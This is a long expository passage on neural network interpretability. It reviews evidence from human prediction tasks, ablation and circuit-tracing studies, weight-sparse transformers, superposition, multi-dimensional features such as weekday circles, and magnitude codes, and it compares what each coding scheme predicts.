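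A prediction score may be low because the captions leave out much of what is in an image. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the measure by comparing the language model's scores with those of 16 participants, and found a correlation of 0.62. But they used only two elements and 14 images, and the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The study also compared averages for whole autoencoders, so the measures could still agree about which elements within one autoencoder are clearest.

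Colin and colleagues' experiments don't depend on these metrics, because people made the choices. But they didn't include an untrained network as a baseline. Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions beat units even in an untrained network. Repeating the task with units and dictionary elements from an untrained ResNet50 would show how much of the 4 to 9 point gain depends on what the network has learned.

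## Does the network itself compute with single units?

People can predict a unit's response without knowing what the network does with it. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and nothing else, but all its weights to the next layer are zero. People would score 100% on this unit, yet the network would behave the same without it. A network can also depend on a unit that people find unclear. In the rotated two-unit example, the next layer needs unit 1 to read out either feature. Researchers therefore have to intervene on units to find out which ones a network uses.

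### What an ablation measures

The usual intervention is an ablation, which fixes a unit's activation at a constant value whatever the input. The resulting fall in accuracy, or rise in loss, measures the unit's importance.

The effect of disabling a unit depends on the constant that replaces its output. A unit that outputs 5 for every image carries no information, but setting it to zero changes the input to every later unit that receives its output, which may greatly harm the network's performance. Setting it to its average changes nothing. However, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their averages harmed image classifiers more than setting them to zero.

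Redundancy can hide a unit's role. Suppose ten units feed into a later unit, which detects dogs whenever its total input exceeds 0.5.

| Input from each unit when a dog is present | All ten units | One removed | Only one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, detected | 9, detected | 1, detected |
| 0.1 | 1, detected | 0.9, detected | 0.1, missed |

In both cases, removing one unit at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Keeping one unit and removing the others distinguishes the cases, because any single unit is enough in the first, while the detector relies on the group in the second.

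Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, that make the model favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Each unit is in a different layer. The researchers measured the effect of removing units by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-word predictions stay the same and grows as they change. Removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random units usually had almost no effect.

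They then removed nearly all the other MLP units in those six layers and tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts.

| Units kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest unit alone produces most of the group's effect, but the other units can replace it. Some groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

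A large effect from ablating a unit doesn't show that the unit carries only one feature, either. If it carries ten, the ablation removes its contribution to all ten.

### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether the units that look most like detectors are also the most important. They studied a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They gave each unit a score for class selectivity:

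selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then set each unit to zero and measured the loss on test images.

In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Removing selective units from the ImageNet network did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units could be misleading.

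They also warned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. CIFAR-10, for example, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that responds equally to every animal and never to a vehicle carries one clear feature, but its class selectivity is only (1 − 0.56)/(1 + 0.56) = 0.29. Removing it could reduce accuracy on all six animal classes. So an important unit with a low score may still carry a single feature, especially in early layers, where units tend to respond to textures and shapes that many classes share.

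### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides what selective units do. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. They then removed one unit at a time and measured the change in accuracy for each class.

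One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class.

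Both studies can be right, because overall accuracy is the average over all classes. The table compares two hypothetical units in a network with 365 classes.

| Effect of removing the unit | Largest loss for a class | Loss of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes lose 20 points each | 20 points | 0.11 points |
| Every class loses 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The first unit is crucial for two classes, but the second looks more than four times as important when measured by overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Removing more selective units did no more damage to overall accuracy, and if anything less, but it did more damage to the class that suffered most.

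Averaging explains less of the result for CIFAR-10, because a loss of 50 points of accuracy in one of its ten classes would lower overall accuracy by 5 points. Redundancy and the use of class labels in place of features may matter more there. Training methods also differed between the studies. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and both studies found that it makes single units less specialised.

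The largest accuracy loss among hundreds of classes is bound to look impressive, even if it arises by chance. Suppose an ablation randomly turned 4% of correct answers into errors and corrected an equal number of errors. With 200 test images per class, at least one of 365 classes would still probably lose about 6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues had a good control for this. They also removed random directions, by rotating the layer's activations, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. Removing units damaged particular classes more than removing random directions did. This is evidence that the native axes are special in what the network uses, as well as in what units respond to.

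However, no class depended on one unit alone. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. A population code would produce this result, but so would a local code in which the network recognises a bedroom from separate units for beds, lamps and curtains.

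Ablation is also limited because the rest of the network was trained to work with the removed unit. It can show that a trained network uses a selective unit, but not that the network needed to learn one. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by penalizing class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that in a follow-up study, reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of their input. Selective units may therefore be one of several workable solutions.

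### Tracing a circuit in a language model

Later work looks for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that can perform a task with the rest of the network disabled. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues compared circuits of MLP units with circuits of sparse autoencoder elements. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". Each sentence is paired with one that switches the subject between singular and plural, here "The secretary near the cars".

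The first step is to estimate how much each unit contributes to the preference m, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. For a unit with activation v on the original sentence and v′ on its partner, the estimate is

(v − v′) × (change in m per unit change in v).

If the activation differs by 2 and the slope is 0.3, meaning that m rises by 0.3 when the activation rises by 1, the estimated contribution is 0.6. The slope is hard to estimate because the network is nonlinear. One established method, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between v′ and v. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given sentence and needs to calculate the slopes only once.

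They averaged the estimates over 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and kept the units with the largest contributions. Then they fixed all the other MLP units at their averages and tested the original model on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with all units − m with no units).

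"No units" means every MLP unit is fixed at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with no units and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.94. A second, opposite test fixed only the circuit's units at their averages. This should remove the preference if the circuit contains everything that matters.

About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP units, so the circuit uses fewer than one in 2,000. The number of different units may be even smaller, because the researchers counted a unit once for each word it acted on.

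### Units against autoencoder elements

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the wrong units: the MLP's outputs, which come after a final weighted sum, instead of the activations just after its nonlinearity. Circuits made from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the outputs. This fits the symmetry argument, under which only the activations have a privileged basis. With integrated gradients, circuits of units were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder elements, but with RelP the difference disappeared. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

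A tie in circuit size could mean that the units are good building blocks or that the autoencoders are poor ones. Size also doesn't measure whether people can understand each part. For example, one unit that contributed strongly to the choice of verb activated positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural words in German and Ukrainian. Its role has something to do with plurals, but a person looking at its strongest examples might struggle to name it.

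Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model trained to follow instructions answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important units for this question, after excluding 12 that were active on every task. They chose 23 of the 257 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer.

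The researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions by varying the activation of a single unit. The network clearly uses this unit to get from a state to its capital. But the 23 units were picked by hand and make up only 9% of the circuit, so they don't show how clear the other units are.

The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections makes this harder. In the agreement task, a circuit drawn from 1,000 units needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

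Circuits for chosen tasks may also be unusually small. Shilov and colleagues instead searched 10 million passages for groups of units that tend to matter together, then tested the groups on new text. For 10.3% of prompts, a group of at most 128 units accounted for the MLP's contribution in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A single group did so across at least twelve layers for only 3.3% of prompts. Because the search examined only the last position in each prompt, it could have missed many groups, and the true percentages could be higher.

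### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can train a network to have small circuits instead of looking for them in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

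Sparse weights favor aligning features with units. In the two-unit example, reading out both features takes two non-zero weights in the local code but four in the rotated code. The same pressure applies in the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average. Circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

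The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One MLP unit responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Understanding a different circuit helped the researchers predict a model's mistakes. The model counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

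Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, though easier to interpret, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. When the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the models interpretable. Some concepts in the sparse models were still spread over several units that also did other things, especially on harder tasks.

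The circuits may also be less faithful than they look. Fixing the other units at their averages removes any interference they normally cause, so a circuit might perform a task alone in a way the full network does not. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit severely harms the network's performance, which is evidence that the network relies on it. But a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text, was much harder to pass. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori reproduces the main results on three language tasks and gives four lines of evidence that the circuits do not match the network's true computations.

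Other models built for sparsity show similar benefits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit of 11 units with a faithfulness of 0.95 for predicting the word "eat" in a story. Circuits for further examples had a median of 12 units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models.

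These results show that training can induce something close to an axis-aligned code. They are not evidence that ordinary networks have one, because the researchers imposed the pressure that favours it. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the sparse and ordinary models by training linear maps between them. They changed one coordinate in the sparse model and converted the change into a direction in the ordinary model, which made the ordinary model more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The ordinary model therefore has a direction that affects this choice, but that direction can involve many of its coordinates.

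### Few units per task, many tasks per unit

A small circuit shows that a task needs few units, but those units may also serve other tasks. In the circuit for quotation marks, the two MLP units and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks. When the researchers checked the circuit's parts on all kinds of training text, some responded to only one thing and others did not.

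In an ordinary network, the overlap could be much greater. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B performs 100,000 different computations, each with 200 of its 459,000 MLP units. The average unit then takes part in about 44 computations (100,000 × 200 / 459,000). It could be one of the few units that matter for verb agreement and still have more than 40 other roles. Someone who studied it only in sentences that test verb agreement would conclude that it was dedicated to agreement.

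## Which coding schemes does the evidence leave possible?

Codes can differ in more than whether one unit or many units carry a feature. A layer may have more features than units or fewer, a feature may need one direction or several, and the network may use the direction of an activation vector or its size. Some of these codes look the same in one experiment but quite different in another.

### Eight codes

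| Code | Small example |
|---|---|
| One feature per unit | Unit 1 responds only to dogs and unit 2 only to cats. |
| Copies | Units 1, 2 and 3 all respond only to dogs. |
| Rotated features | Dogs give two units the activations (0.71, 0.71) and cats give them (0.71, −0.71). |
| Superposition | Dogs, cats and cars share two units, in directions 120 degrees apart. |
| Group of whole units | Units 1 and 2 together carry the angle of an edge, and no other feature uses them. |
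| Multi-dimensional feature | The days of the week form a circle in a plane that cuts across hundreds of units. |
| Magnitude code | A unit with the activation 3.72 stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 in that order. |
| Partly aligned code | Dogs give unit 1 an activation of 0.9 and units 2 and 3 an activation of 0.3 each, and other features also use these units. |

Three units that are copies of one another, all responding to dogs, technically form a population code because the direction for dogs has three non-zero weights, yet each unit has one clear meaning. When a group of whole units encodes the angle of an edge, you can't read the angle from any single unit, but the group encodes nothing else. De Varda and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside because they were looking for features that cut across the axes.

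A network can combine these codes. For example, a circle can lie in the plane of two whole units or share its plane with other features in superposition.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

Superposition means that features are directions and that there are more features than units. A unit can respond to unrelated things even if one of these claims is false, so polysemantic units don't prove superposition, though researchers often take them as a sign of it.

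To begin with, a layer may have few features that simply don't line up with its units. Suppose a layer has to help multiply two numbers, x and y. One way uses the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4.

A layer can multiply two numbers, x and y, by computing ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. If x is 3 and y is 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Some units then respond to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varies one number at a time will find that every unit responds to both and may call them all polysemantic, although the layer handles only two variables. Each unit could instead be said to represent one feature, either x + y or x − y, but that kind of explanation is less convincing for a unit that responds to poetry and dice.

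A nonlinearity pushes training away from such codes, but the push can be weak. If two features rarely occur together, a code that confuses them only when they do will rarely cause errors, and the randomness of training can outweigh such a small penalty.

The difference affects how the features can be recovered. If the features are at right angles and there are no more of them than units, some rotation gives each feature its own axis. In superposition, no rotation can do this because there are more features than axes.

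Alternatively, features may not be directions at all. The magnitude code is one example.

The most extreme alternative is a code with no meaningful features. Suppose a network memorises eight unrelated photographs with three units by numbering them from 0 to 7 in binary. The first unit, which holds the leftmost digit, is on for photographs 4, 5, 6 and 7, which have nothing in common. The code also can't represent two photographs at once, because adding 011 (photograph 3) to 100 (photograph 4) gives 111, which is photograph 7. Theorists have constructed networks that pack information in a similar way, but many of these need extremely large or small weights that training is unlikely to produce.

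Some evidence suggests that real activations add up. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision transformer one image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The sum of the activations for the two separate objects closely resembled the activations for the combined image. Across ten such examples, the resemblance was statistically significant in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels.

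This counts against binary numbering as a general scheme, though ten examples are few. It doesn't show that there are more features than units, because a code with one feature per unit would pass the same test. The researchers call the result superposition, following an older definition by Smolensky that requires only addition. They also argue that training a classifier recovers the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation. Rotations are linear transformations, so this theory doesn't establish whether the variables line up with units.

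### Circles and curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, which would make a location two features. A dog's breed splits into many features, because a dog has only one breed. A position on a circle can't be split in either way.

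To find such features, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder elements that pointed in similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, separate groups arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

A unit that helps represent such a circle can look like a detector for one value. If the seven days are evenly spaced and a unit's axis points towards Tuesday, its activation is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, −0.22 for Sunday and Thursday, and −0.90 for Friday and Saturday. Its top examples all mention Tuesday, even though the unit helps represent every day.

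Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for that word. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

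Changing the starting point doesn't show how the model gets from there to the answer. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The months form a circle at the point where the question names the month. But at the end of the question, where layer 18 combines the two numbers, the researchers found no clear circle of months.

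They confirmed this by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt produced either the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 MLP units, about 0.2% of those in that layer. The units fall into separate clusters, each of which tracks the sum with a different period. For example, a period of 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and a period of 10 gives the last digit. This is close to a code that uses groups of whole units, although the same units may also contribute to other computations.

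The weekday circle may not be a continuous feature either. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They then looked for anything that might lie between the days.

Time of day didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days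 didn't fill the gaps either, because it mostly pulled the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the days.

The circle of weekdays could therefore be seven ordinary directions that share a plane. That would be superposition, much like the pentagon of five features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. But weekdays are discrete values, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous property such as colour would behave differently.

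### Curved features and sparse autoencoders

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied colour, temperature and age as well as weekdays. A manifold here is a smooth line or surface, possibly curved, on which the activations for a concept lie. They write the activation vector as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …,

where m₁ is a position on the first concept's manifold and f₁ places that manifold in activation space. If every manifold is a straight line from the origin, this becomes the usual sum of features along fixed directions. They adopt the formula as a working model and don't assert that networks obey it. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that colours lie on a curved surface, and that moving between values of a concept changed the model's output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest caution about the smoothness: for weekdays, they saw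 smooth changes when they intervened close to the output, but steps when they intervened early.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curved feature, such as colour, in two ways. It can use the same few elements for every colour and vary their strengths, or assign different elements to different parts of the surface, such as one for reds and another for oranges. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders use an untidy mixture of both.

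In a human test of learned directions, people would probably find an element for orange very clear. But they would have no way to tell that it is one piece of a colour surface, or that a second autoencoder might have divided that surface differently.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of autoencoder also builds in its own assumptions about the code. In a standard ReLU autoencoder, an element is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest elements for every input. It can separate concepts by angle, but it assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions. It would therefore do poorly on a layer that represents truth along a line and weekdays in a plane.

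Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE without these two restrictions, and it found concepts that the others missed. So if a dictionary does no better than single units, it may be based on the wrong assumptions about geometry. Conversely, Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can have many nearly perpendicular elements, with only a few active at a time, and still not match anything people understand.

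### Storing a sequence by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that doesn't give each feature a direction. They trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory, to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30.

The smallest networks store every position in the same directions, but at different scales. If a, b and c are the vectors for three symbols, the memory is something like

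a + 0.1b + 0.01c.

The network first outputs the symbol with the largest scale, here a. It then uses that output, fed back as the next input, to remove a from the memory, which leaves b with the largest scale. The code suits a small memory because it needs only 30 directions, while a separate direction for every combination of symbol and position would require about 300.

The researchers tested the idea by trying to replace one symbol in the memory without disturbing the others. The table gives the success rates for three methods.

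| What the intervention assumes | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own directions | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Each pair of neighbouring positions has its own directions | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Each position has its own scale | 87% | 91% | 94% |

In the 64-unit network, only the intervention based on scale works. The 1,024-unit network uses separate groups of whole units for different positions, but this intervention works there too. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it is flexible enough to imitate the larger network's code, so a successful intervention doesn't by itself show which code a network uses.

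A magnitude code would badly mislead anyone who studied single units, because the first symbol would largely determine which sequences activate a unit most, and the later symbols would look like noise.

The task suits this code unusually well because the network never has to use the symbols out of order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, but they tested only one type of recurrent network.

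### Neurons with two meaningful ends

In November 2026, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues published *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a study of neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V4. For each neuron, they trained a model to predict its responses, then ran the model on 1.2 million photographs to search for the images that would excite or suppress the neuron most.

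Many neurons fire at a moderate rate even when the screen is grey, so their firing can fall as well as rise. The researchers focused on neurons with such graded responses, 315 of 443 in V1 and 168 of 205 in V4. As expected, the images that excited a neuron most tended to resemble one another. For nearly all these neurons, the images that suppressed the neuron most also resembled one another. One kind of contour or texture might excite a V4 neuron while a quite different kind suppressed it. The features that suppressed one neuron often excited others.

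For V4, the researchers predicted each neuron's response to a photograph from how closely the photograph resembled the neuron's most exciting and most suppressing images. This accounted for 23% of the variation in the modelled responses, compared with 4% when they used random images. Most of these results depend on the models, which predicted only about half of the recorded V4 neurons well enough to use. But the researchers also checked photographs that the animals had seen, and the one with the lowest predicted response usually pushed a neuron's firing below its normal rate.

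Someone who saw only the images that most excite such a neuron would miss half of what it does, as with unit 2 in the two-unit example. Borowski and colleagues' task can reveal the other half because it also includes the images that excite the neuron least.

If both ends of a neuron's activation range are meaningful, several codes are possible. The neuron might carry a single feature that runs from one extreme to the other, as temperature runs from cold to hot. Or it might carry two separate features with opposite signs. The toy model of superposition learned such pairs when it had to fit four features into two units.

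### What each code predicts

The table compares the codes, including binary numbering, on the assumption that people would recognise the features and that the method for learning directions works well.

| Code | People's scores on single units | Axes after a random rotation | Learned directions | Removing one unit | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per unit | High over the whole activation range | Much less clear than units | No clearer than units | Damages one feature | Against it for whole layers; fits some units |
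| Copies | High, with several units alike | Much less clear | Less noisy, but no clearer | Does little until all the copies are gone | Against it for whole layers; some copies exist |
| Rotated features | Good on extreme images, worse on others | As clear as units | Clearer; no more directions than units | Weakens several features | Against arbitrary rotations in some layers |
| Superposition | Good on extreme images, worse on others | As clear as units, unless features keep to a few units each | Clearer; more directions than units | Weakens several features | Open |
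| Group of whole units | Partial; each unit shows one side of the feature | Less clear | Clear only as a group | Distorts one feature | Open |
| Multi-dimensional feature | Partial; each unit favours some values | Depends on how the feature's plane lies | Each direction covers some of the values | Distorts some values more than others | Open |
| Magnitude code | Reflect mainly the largest item | As clear as units | Poor; each direction mixes the items | Damages many items | Found only in small recurrent networks |
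| Binary numbering | Near chance | No clearer | Poor | Confuses pairs of items | Unlikely as a general scheme |
| Partly aligned code | Better than random directions, worse than the best ones | Somewhat less clear | Clearer than units | Damages a few features most | Fits several averages, but so do mixtures |

No single result rules out a layer in which each unit carries one feature, but several count against it. AlexNet's monarch butterfly unit responded only weakly or moderately to most monarchs. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a clear direction for Hebrew text but no unit that matched it. In the language models that de Varda and colleagues tested, the best rotation beat the native axes on every comparison. The Hebrew result is the most direct evidence, because an overly broad label can't explain it.

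The evidence against a completely arbitrary rotation is at least as good for some layers of image networks. Random rotations removed most of the concept detectors in AlexNet and reduced the agreement between separately trained networks. Removing a random direction also did less damage to particular classes than removing a unit. These results don't exclude codes in which each feature uses a few particular units.

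Superposition is hard to confirm because it depends on how many features a network has. Researchers choose how many elements a sparse autoencoder has, so having more elements than units doesn't show that there are more features than units. Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had more elements for base64 text. If the network represents base64 text as a region of a curved surface, each dictionary could be a reasonable way to divide that region.

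Averages also hide the difference between a partly aligned code and a mixture of codes. Take the idealised layer of 256 units and 256 perpendicular features, and match each feature with the native axis that correlates with it best. If every feature is spread evenly over four units, the average correlation is 0.50. Now suppose that 35% of the features have their own units, while the rest point in random directions among the remaining units, with a best correlation of about 0.23. The average is

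0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.23 = 0.50.

Both layers average 0.19 after a random rotation and 1.00 after the best possible one. A rotation test that reports only averages therefore can't distinguish them, even though about a third of the units in the mixed layer are perfectly clear and none in the other layer are. People's average scores can't distinguish such layers either.

### Different codes in different places

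The answer may differ between networks. Under the symmetry argument, the axes of hidden MLP units are special but those of the residual stream are not, and native axes seem closer to the best rotation in vision networks than in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a language model's axes are a compromise, concentrated enough to limit interference but spread out enough to fit many features into a fixed number of units. They found a similar pattern in Mamba, which is not a transformer, so attention is probably not the cause.

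A network's size can affect its coding scheme even when the task and the type of network stay the same. Csordás and colleagues' 64-unit network stored positions by scale, while their 1,024-unit network used a separate group of units for each position.

The code can also change within a single network. When Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, it represents "August" as a point on a circle of twelve months. By layer 18 it represents the sum as a number, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It represents the answer as a point on the circle of months only in layers 22 to 25.
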